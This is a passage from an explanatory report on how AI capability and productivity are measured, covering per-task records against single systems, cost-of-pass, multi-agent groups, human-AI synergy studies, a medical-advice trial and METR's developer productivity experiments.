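The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose the general system fails all three tasks on the same 30% of jobs, perhaps because those jobs involve badly scanned documents. It then completes 70% of jobs instead of 34%. If the specialists' successes are still independent, their handoffs must now work about 98% of the time to keep their lead. A table of task scores doesn't show whether failures overlap, so someone has to test the systems on whole jobs.

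### Records and capability levels

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights organisation, collected published results on many AI tasks and tracked progress on each. Collections like this show where the field has advanced. But if different systems hold the records, the collection gives no evidence that any one system could match them all.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators (2025) cover more than individual benchmarks. They rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine scales of human ability, and different systems set the levels.

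| Scale | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as ChatGPT's |
| Social interaction | 2 | ChatGPT 4o and Sony's AIBO robot |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning programs and other symbolic systems |
| Creativity | 3 | Recent generative models and AlphaZero |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2–3 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI |
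| Vision | 3 | A sample of 120 applications |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

Problem solving shows why assessing a single system would produce a different result. Planning programs outperform people in well-defined areas such as logistics, but someone has to state the problem in formal terms. Language models accept problems in ordinary language, which is a level 3 ability, but the OECD puts the kinds of problem they can reliably handle closer to level 1.

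However, the levels do not always reflect the best result achieved. Three of the 120 vision applications reached level 4, but the OECD took level 3 as the highest level with robust performance. The OECD also does not combine the strengths of different systems within a scale. AIBO has a body and a basic ability to perceive social cues, while ChatGPT is better at remembering and at solving social problems. Both are at level 2, and taking the better of the two on every dimension would describe a system that nobody has built.

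Averaging the nine levels would also be a mistake, because they are ranks, and the step from 2 to 3 in language may be much larger or smaller than the same step in manipulation. The evidence varies too, from benchmark results to interviews with researchers. The OECD published the indicators as a beta version, and many of the ratings refer to models that were old by 2026.

### The cheapest system for each problem

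Users can also choose a system by cost. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, call the cost per success a model's cost-of-pass and calculate it separately for each problem:

v(m, p) = C(m, p) / R(m, p)

C is the cost of one attempt by model m at problem p, and R is the probability that the attempt succeeds. A model that never solves the problem has an infinite cost-of-pass. The frontier cost-of-pass is the lowest among all the available models and a human expert, so the cheapest option can differ from one problem to the next.

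Suppose a small model costs $0.01 per attempt, solves an easy problem half the time and never solves a hard one. A reasoning model costs $0.50 per attempt, always solves the easy problem and solves the hard one a quarter of the time. A human expert costs $10 for either problem.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model or expert | $0.02 | $10.00 | $5.01 |
| Reasoning model or expert | $0.50 | $2.00 | $1.25 |
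| All three available | $0.02 | $2.00 | $1.01 |

Erol and colleagues did this calculation for ten models on six datasets. The table gives the average cost in dollars for four of those models on three of the datasets. As in the example, the expert takes over any problem they can solve more cheaply than the model.

| | Two-digit addition | GPQA-Diamond (science) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
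| Llama-3.1-8B, lightweight | 0.000048 | 18.58 | 15.33 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, large | 0.00069 | 10.43 | 8.67 |
| OpenAI o1, reasoning | 0.019 | 8.07 | 2.85 |
| OpenAI o3-mini, reasoning | 0.0011 | 8.18 | 2.03 |

Every model can add two-digit numbers, so the cheapest one is the best choice for that task, at about 1/400 of o1's cost. On the mathematics problems, o1 and o3-mini are worth their higher prices because they succeed more often.

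The researchers then removed one family of models at a time. Without reasoning models, the frontier cost on AIME would have been about five times as high. On GPQA-Diamond, removing the reasoning models would have doubled the cost, and removing either the lightweight or the large models would have raised it by about half. The o1 model was the best single choice on that dataset, but all three families lowered the cost of some questions, which an average for each model would not have shown.

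New releases reduced the frontier cost between May 2024 and February 2025. The part of the cost that was still falling halved about every 2.6 months on the mathematics dataset MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME. As with a record score, adding a model can only improve this measure or leave it unchanged.

The real cost to a user may be higher. The formula leaves out the cost of checking answers, although someone who buys repeated attempts has to recognise the correct one. The researchers also assume that the user knows in advance which model is cheapest for each problem. They estimate the human cost from typical pay and working time, and assume that a qualified expert is almost always right.

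### Separate abilities and bundled jobs

Choosing a different system for each problem works when the problems are separate, but in customer service they often aren't. A customer might send a photograph of a broken kettle and ask whether the guarantee covers it. If a vision system reports "cracked casing" to a language system, the reply can be fluent and still wrong, because the answer might depend on a scorch mark that the report left out. The vision system has no information that scorch marks matter, and nothing in its report prompts the language system to ask about them.

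Brundage's customer-service example illustrates this problem, and he concluded that a forecast of automation also has to model how easily abilities can be integrated. The example is dated, since general models such as GPT-4o take both text and images. His argument still applies to abilities that remain in separate systems, such as conversation and the skilled handling of objects.

Integration matters for many jobs because employers often bundle tasks. Brundage takes this point from the economist David Autor, who wrote in 2013 about workers who provide several services at once, such as a waiter who brings the food and chats with the customer. A machine that only carries plates replaces only part of what the customer is paying for. The restaurant could have the machine carry the plates and a person talk to customers, but the service would then depend on how well the two work together.

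A specialised system's score can also depend on extensive expert help. Brundage notes that a system with human-level performance may have little economic effect if experts must spend a lot of time adapting it to each new domain. A company that joins three specialised systems may have to pay for this work three times, and again whenever one of the tasks changes.

Brundage suggested borrowing a model of integration that Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed for human intelligence in 2006. In their model, mental abilities help one another develop, which would explain the correlations that Spearman observed. For AI, an interaction could be positive, if combining abilities improves them, or negative, if a system loses some of one ability when it gains another.

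Brundage did not write down an equation, but a simple one for two abilities would be:

x₁ = k₁ + m·x₂

x₂ = k₂ + m·x₁

Here k₁ and k₂ are the levels of the two abilities in separate systems, x₁ and x₂ are their levels in one combined system, and m is the strength of the interaction. Suppose separate systems score 90 on language and 85 on perception. If their successes are independent and handoffs between them are perfect, the two systems would complete 77% of jobs that need both abilities.

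| Interaction, m | Language | Perception | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 94.5 | 89.7 | 85% |
| 0 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 77% |
| −0.10 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 63% |

A forecaster could estimate trends in each ability and in m, but data on m is hard to find. The correlations behind latent capability scores aren't enough, since they may only reflect the scale of training. A better test would be to train similar systems on one ability, on the other, and on both, with the same amount of training for each ability.

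The OECD's robotic intelligence scale comes closest to measuring integration directly. It covers robots that have to perceive, move, communicate and solve problems in the same environment. The OECD puts AI at level 2 on this scale and at level 3 on the language and vision scales. That gap could reflect the difficulty of integration, but it could also reflect weak manipulation, which is at level 2 as well. A robot with clumsy hands would score badly on the robotic intelligence scale even if its abilities worked together perfectly.

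### Groups of agents as the unit

If several systems regularly work together, researchers can test the group as they would test one agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, an influential account of AI as groups of systems, Drexler (2019) describes AI systems as providers of services and objects to picturing very advanced AI as a single mind that pursues its goals. The reference page *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. On this view, general intelligence can belong to a flexible collection of services.

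Drexler's account allows one trained network to provide several services. The same general model can translate a contract under one set of instructions and check its figures under another. The number of services can therefore differ from the number of models, so a tester needs to describe both the services and the models.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to perform any task that humans can routinely perform. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of AGI. The agents would send each task to the agent with the most skill or the best tools, and split up any task that no agent could do alone.

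Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of agents producing a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, and agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends, and agent A combines the results. The researchers conclude that the group has a capability that none of its members has.

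The conclusion depends on what each member is allowed to use. Agent B can't run code in this example, but if it could, it might be able to write the whole report. A fair test would give the best single agent all the group's tools and the same total budget, then compare its score with the group's. Otherwise, the group may score higher only because it has more tools.

There are economic reasons to expect groups like this. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most advanced models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. The cost-of-pass results support this for arithmetic, but on AIME the models that were cheapest per attempt were among the most expensive per correct answer. Protocols such as Agent2Agent, which let one agent find and call another, reduce the cost of connecting agents.

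Tomašev and colleagues propose recognising a patchwork AGI by checking whether a network routinely solves tasks that no single member can solve, over a wide enough range of abilities. They would also track the most complex tasks that the best groups can complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new capabilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form. The researchers would still count a network that includes people as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the people did only narrow tasks and the agents set the objectives.

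They warn that a better orchestrator could suddenly make a network much more capable. In the earlier example, if handoffs between the three specialists succeed 60% of the time, the group completes 26% of jobs, fewer than the general system. If a new orchestrator raises that rate to 95%, the group completes 66%, but tests of the individual specialists would show no change.

### When a group beats one agent

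*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups under controlled conditions. It tested 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Every configuration had the same tools and task instructions. Groups and single agents also had the same maximum number of total steps, so a group had to divide its steps among its members.

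They tested four kinds of group. In an independent group, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised group has an orchestrator that assigns the work and checks it. In a decentralised group, the agents debate one another over several rounds. A hybrid group has an orchestrator and also lets the agents exchange messages directly.

The table shows average success rates for single agents and for the best group reported on each benchmark.

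| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group reported |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid |

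Scores on the financial tasks rose 28 points because agents could work on separate parts at the same time. One looked at news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third studied the effects on the business. A single agent tended to search one source after another and run out of steps before covering enough.

The steps of a PlanCraft task must be done in order. To make a diorite wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents added messages but no useful work. Independent groups did worst, at 17.0%.

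The differences on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified are too small to support a conclusion. The researchers used only 20 tasks from each, and the margin of error for a single configuration was typically about 20 points either way.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that groups of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less left to gain and the overhead of coordination remains. The rule fits the financial and planning tasks. It fits Workbench less well, since decentralised groups did better than single agents there even though single agents already succeeded 63% of the time. On Terminal-Bench, centralised groups did worse than single agents, which were well below the threshold.

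The statistical support is also weaker than the rule suggests. The researchers' model includes a term for how gains from extra agents shrink as the single-agent score rises. This term was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the fact that configurations on the same benchmark are not independent. The model still picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice, but it was much worse at predicting actual success rates on a new benchmark.

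It is also unclear whether the arrangements used equal numbers of tokens. The study reports the same average token budget for every arrangement and nearly the same average success rate for single agents (46.6%) and centralised groups (46.3%), but also that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. These figures cannot all be true if both used the same number of tokens. If the groups used more, the comparison favoured them, which makes their losses on planning even more striking.

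The study reports that independent groups amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised groups 4.4-fold, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. Independent groups failed 63% of tasks on average, compared with 53% for single agents.

### Copies, specialists and the size of a group

The agents in most of these groups were copies of one model with different instructions. In the three-task example, this is like using three copies of the general system. Each still succeeds 70% of the time, so the copies complete 34% of jobs with perfect handoffs and 28% if each handoff works 90% of the time. Dividing a job among copies can help only if it brings something else, such as a wider search or a second opinion. Kim and colleagues found that a wider search helped in finance but not in planning.

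Their study is therefore weak evidence against a patchwork of real specialists. They tested 13 mixed groups on web research. On average, centralised mixtures scored 12.6 points lower than groups made up entirely of the stronger model, and decentralised mixtures scored 2 points higher. But these mixtures combined stronger and weaker general models, and none contained systems with complementary skills like those of the three specialists.

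More agents also means more communication. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula to the average number of turns, T, that a group of n agents takes:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

It gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten, so turns per agent roughly double. The figure for ten is extrapolated, since the researchers tested at most nine agents. With a fixed budget, each agent has less left for its own work as the group grows. Groups using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised groups did best with fewer than seven, and centralised groups gained little from having more than five.

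*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for groups of agents that build web applications. Tokens per agent fell until a group had about eight agents and then rose. Total tokens kept rising as agents joined, so a group of eight used more tokens overall than a smaller group. Tokens per agent doesn't measure how much faster or better the larger groups worked, so it isn't enough to determine the best size.

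### Whether general models still trail specialists

In the three-task example, the gap between the per-task average and the best single average is 20 points. If general models were catching up with specialists everywhere, this gap would shrink towards zero. In the comparisons from 2025 and 2026, general models are ahead in some areas and behind in others.

General-purpose systems lead specialised ones in language. The OECD puts ChatGPT at level 3 and Apple's Siri, which it treats as a more narrowly trained system, at level 2. In 2025 it found that specialised programs were still ahead of language models in well-defined planning. Its best examples of object manipulation were also specialised systems, robot arms that do set tasks in controlled surroundings.

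In vision, single systems have had mixed results against specialists. GPT-4o trailed the specialists in 2025, while Vision Banana in 2026 beat one on ReasonSeg by 14 points and trailed another on Cityscapes by the same margin. Vision Banana averages 74.6 across these two benchmarks, about 7 points below the 81.8 average of the best score on each. Two benchmarks are far too few to represent vision, and Vision Banana needed help from a language model on ReasonSeg, so that result came from a combination of systems.

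Specialised and general systems are also becoming harder to tell apart. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a harness built for one field can turn a general model into a specialist by making it better in that field and worse elsewhere. If testers count every such variant as a specialist, the best score on each task will nearly always belong to a specialist, even when all the variants use the same model.

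The gap between general models and specialists could shrink even if general models fell short of what specialists could achieve. Like AlphaZero, a general model can spread its development costs over many uses, so companies may stop building specialists for tasks on which a general model is good enough. General models would then catch up with specialist records that nobody was trying to improve.

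## People and machines working together

The best score on each task describes AI systems working without people, but many of these systems work alongside people. A human-machine system consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems working on the same task, and its score is their joint result. Researchers interpret that score by comparing it with the scores that the people and the AI systems each achieve alone.

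### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose that a person scores 60 on a task, an AI system scores 80, and the person using the AI scores 72. Two differences describe the result:

augmentation = joint score − person alone = 72 − 60 = +12

synergy = joint score − better of person alone and AI alone = 72 − 80 = −8

The AI helped the person, but the AI would have done better by itself.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, explain when each measure is appropriate. Measuring augmentation is useful where law, ethics or safety requires an organisation to keep a person in the job. Synergy matters more where there is no such requirement, because the organisation could use whichever of the person or the AI performs better alone. Many studies can measure only augmentation. The MASAI breast-screening trial, for example, could not measure synergy because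 it had no group in which the AI read the scans alone.

Synergy can fall even when the AI and the person using it both score higher. If the next version of the AI scores 90 alone and the person using it scores 76, augmentation rises from 12 to 16, but synergy falls from −8 to −14. A series of synergy scores is therefore a poor measure of progress unless the scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together are also available.

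### Human help as a cost and as a contribution

Brundage thought that if two systems perform equally well, the one that needed less human help represents more progress. His example is DQN, a DeepMind program that learned a wide range of Atari video games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game or telling it what to look for on the screen. He thought the quality of the help matters too, so a result that a non-expert can get from a system represents more progress than the same result obtained with a graduate student's labour.

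But more human input can also accompany more progress, if it lets the person and machine together reach a higher level or work faster. Brundage therefore stressed that less help means more progress only when other things are equal. Suppose a system scores 80 with ten hours of expert help. A successor that scores 80 with one hour of help is an advance, and so is one that scores 90 with ten hours. A successor that scores 90 with twenty hours is harder to judge, because both the score and the help have increased.

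Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, argues that when a task seems fully automated, people have usually taken on new subtasks that keep the system working. He calls this "incomplete automation". For example, a restaurant customer who orders by phone does part of a waiter's job without pay. Workers' new subtasks include setting goals, monitoring AI systems, fitting their decisions into other work and preparing their training material.

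Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours. An AI system takes over subtasks that accounted for eight of those hours, but the analyst now spends three hours writing instructions and checking the result. The analyst's time falls from ten hours to five. A study that counted only the original subtasks would report a fall to two hours.

Hernández-Orallo also thinks that tests should let people use their normal AI tools, as many mathematics exams allow calculators. He gives the example of a navigation app, which shows routes while its user chooses where to go and how. Allowing such tools makes it less clear what "person alone" means in the formulas. If people normally work with a search engine and a spell checker, testing them without those tools would make a new AI tool look more helpful than it is.

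### What hundreds of experiments show

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put accuracy, errors and quality ratings on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results vary), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

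The same researchers studied the question again in October 2026, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). This time they covered only generative AI, such as language models, whereas most of the AI in the earlier experiments was not generative. The table gives both sets of results, with 95% intervals.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, g | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
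| Synergy, g | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Comparisons used for synergy | 370 | 171 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but on average they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The synergy estimates have overlapping intervals and come from experiments that used different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't show that collaboration has worsened.

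The augmentation estimate for 2026 comes from 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, so fewer than one in ten could be used to measure synergy. A manager therefore can't learn from most published experiments with generative AI whether the person added anything to what the AI would have done alone. AI agents found the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and they acknowledge that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics.

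Neither average is much use for predicting the result in a particular job, because results varied widely between experiments. They depended partly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The 2024 paper describes an earlier study in which people did different tasks with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy.

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Classifying bird images |
|---|---|---|
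| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Augmentation | +14 | +9 |
| Synergy | −4 | +9 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. A rough calculation of how much this matters assumes that the person and the AI make independent mistakes and that the person always keeps an answer when both are right. For hotel reviews, exactly one of them is right in 48% of cases. The joint score implies that people chose the right answer in about 60% of those cases, while always following the AI would have given the right answer in 69%. For birds, people chose correctly in about 86% of such cases, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

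The same pattern appeared across the 2024 experiments. Synergy averaged +0.46 when the person alone did better than the AI alone, and −0.54 when the AI did better. So as AI systems overtake people at more tasks, adding a person to make the final decision becomes more likely to lower the score, unless people get better at knowing when to defer to the AI.

Another way to avoid the problem is to give each partner different parts of the work. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with higher augmentation and synergy. This is encouraging but not proof, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

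The evidence on other features is less consistent. In the 2024 analysis, synergy was −0.27 for decisions between fixed options and +0.19 for tasks such as writing, though the second figure could be due to chance. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in that analysis, but in 2026 they were associated with greater augmentation. The 2024 analysis left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where working together might matter most.

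### Medical advice from a language model

An AI's own score can also differ greatly from the joint score when the person has to describe the problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to handle medical scenarios as if they were at home. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

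The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which for most people was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
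| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models chose the best response about as often as the control group, but the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group. Since the control group could search the internet, the comparison shows that these models were no better than people's usual resources, which is a harder test than comparing them with no help.

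Information was lost at several points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, so in about a quarter of the cases they could solve alone, they failed to mention one before the person had to choose. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out some of the necessary information. The models also responded inconsistently. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

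Participants then failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than the models' suggestions.

The model's score when tested alone also depended on human work, because doctors had already written a clear description with everything it needed. A patient with a headache has to decide which details matter. In Hernández-Orallo's terms, describing the case is a subtask that the test of the model alone leaves out.

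Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. The models did well on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, but these scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20%. When a language model simulated the patients, scores were higher and only weakly related to those of the real participants. The models tested were old by the time the study appeared, so its percentages may not apply to current systems. Newer models might ask better questions, but finding out would require another test with people.

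### Experienced developers with and without AI

The participants in the medical study were not experts, but METR studied experts working on problems they knew well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers first listed the tasks, and each task was then randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most of them used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

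The outcome was the change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

S was +0.19, so a task that took two hours without AI took about two hours and 23 minutes when AI was allowed. Before the trial, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut it by 20%.

Because the tasks were fixed before the coin flip, developers could not appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting a task into several. But the sample was small, and the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. The projects were also large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show AI is useless in other settings.

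An earlier trial found the opposite. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and found that AI cut their time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The researchers chose that task, whereas METR's developers worked on their own projects. Developers who know a project well have less to gain from an AI tool, which may explain part of the difference.

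### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. In February 2026, METR reported that AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR considers both estimates unreliable.

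Fewer developers were willing to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

An invented example shows how much bias this can produce. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take the same time without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 23%. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining 70 is about 11%, and assigning those 70 by a fair coin flip does not correct the bias.

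*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a 20% speedup, compared with about 6% in the trial overall. Its assumptions were chosen to favour large speedups, so the 20% figure shows what selection could have hidden and isn't a best estimate.

Two other problems affected the time measurements. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task took.

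METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much faster. It is considering shorter, better-paid trials. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would stop them from withholding tasks, but would give people who dislike working without AI more reason to refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same tasks would solve that problem but make the trial less realistic.

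### Speed and value

Surveys are a cheaper alternative, although the first trial showed that people can be wrong about whether AI makes them faster. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded.

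People who have AI tend to take on extra work that it makes faster. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 30 on essential experiments that AI doesn't speed up and 10 on charts and dashboards that would have taken 90 hours without it. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher is three times as fast. But if an hour of experiments is worth one unit, and dashboards that would take an hour without AI are worth only a fifth of a unit, the week's work is worth 30 + 18 = 48 units. That is 20% more than the 40 units from a week spent entirely on experiments.

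Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier overestimates, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample probably isn't typical.

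### The case for scoring teams

If scores for AI alone don't predict what people achieve with it, benchmarks could make teams of people and AI the standard unit. Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed this in *Centaur Evaluations* (2025), where a centaur is a person and an AI system working together. *UpBench* (2025) describes their proposal as a shift from evaluating agents alone to measuring how well people and AI solve tasks together.

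Part of their argument is that researchers improve what benchmarks reward, and most benchmarks reward systems for outperforming people while working alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) makes a similar case and cites research in which maximising an AI's own accuracy made the human-AI team perform worse, because people couldn't predict when the AI would fail. It also notes that some safety tests already use the team as the unit, such as tests of whether AI could help someone design a biological weapon.

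The paper proposes starting with real software problems, solved under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person working with the AI in real time, and a person who hands work over to the AI and returns to it later. The first two conditions are the baselines for measuring augmentation and synergy. Participants would also solve problems unaided before and after working with the AI, to show whether it had improved or weakened their skills.

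The most obvious objection is the expense and effort. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, testers need about 190 people with AI and another 190 without it to measure augmentation to within 3 points. They have to recruit these participants, usually pay them, and obtain ethical approval. Running a benchmark on each new version of a model alone requires none of this.

Supporters suggest using simulated users for early tests and saving real participants for systems close to release. The medical study shows the risk of this compromise, since its simulated patients gave a misleading picture of real ones.

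Users also differ, particularly in how well they work with AI. A joint score of 72 could mean that everyone scores about 72, or that half score 90 and half score 54. Two teams with the same AI can also score differently for reasons unrelated to progress in AI. At this level, the unit of analysis therefore includes the people, their training and the time they have had to learn the tool, as well as the model and harness.

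Results can also be out of date before they are published. Vaccaro and colleagues designed their 2026 analysis to update itself as new papers come out, which removes the delay in combining studies. But the experiments still take time, and so does peer review, which every included paper had to pass. METR also found that a tool's popularity can make it harder to recruit people for the group that works without it.

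### One company's attempt to double its output

Researchers can study large organisations for longer and with more data, but usually without random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging.

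The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Early adopters of AI had been more productive to begin with, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. They compared each developer with their own earlier output instead:

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β₁ Adoptedᵢₜ + β₂ Postₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests by developer i in month t, αᵢ is that developer's usual level, and Adopted equals 1 in months when the developer uses AI. Post captures the change after the company announced its goal, and ε is the unexplained part. A β₁ of 0.11 would mean that adopting AI raises output by about 12%. The output of developers whose AI use did not change in the same months shows what would probably have happened without adoption.

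Output changed little when the company announced the goal. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The company came close to doubling its output per person only in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. With strict controls for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the gain from AI was about 1.5 times, so some of the rise may have had other causes.

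Because the rise was slow, a trial that tested these developers in their first weeks with AI would have found a gain of about 12% and missed most of the later increase.

Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain, and the additional pull requests were larger, so developers did not reach the goal just by working longer or dividing their work into smaller pieces. But the gains were concentrated in newer code and barely present in the oldest parts. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

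The work of checking also increased. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, people increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated reviews soon covered more changes than human ones. The share of changes that the company later had to undo and the rate of fixes after merging both stayed about the same. That is a good sign, but the company's measure did not distinguish changes that a colleague had examined carefully from those that nobody had.

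### From code written to software released

Software has to pass through several stages before anyone uses it, and the gain from AI can shrink at each one. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their AI use. Commits, the saved changes that build up a program, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% once they also had agents that work on their own. With all three, releases of finished software rose by only about 30%.

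Figures that Quartz (2026) reports from the study show this narrowing for the second generation of tools, the interactive agents.

| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 741% |
| Commits | 140% |
| Code submitted for review | 65% |
| Releases | 20% |

Lines of code are a poor measure of work because AI can write longer programs that do the same thing, so some of the drop after the first row may reflect wordier code. The later drops are harder to explain that way, because a release is a product its developers considered finished.

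An example shows why the gain shrinks. Suppose a new feature takes 4 hours to code and 6 hours to plan, test and review. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, coding takes 1.4 hours and the whole feature takes 7.4. The developer can then finish 35% more features in the same time. Even if coding took no time at all, the gain would be only 67%, because the other 6 hours would remain.

Demirer and colleagues express the same idea with the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A standard formula for combining two inputs shows what this implies:

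Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is output, A is the work that AI speeds up, and H is the human work that remains. The power of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are an assumption for this example. If A rises to 2.8 times its former level and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even if A rose without limit, output would rise by only 26%. With an elasticity of 1, the same 2.8-fold rise in A would increase output by 67%.

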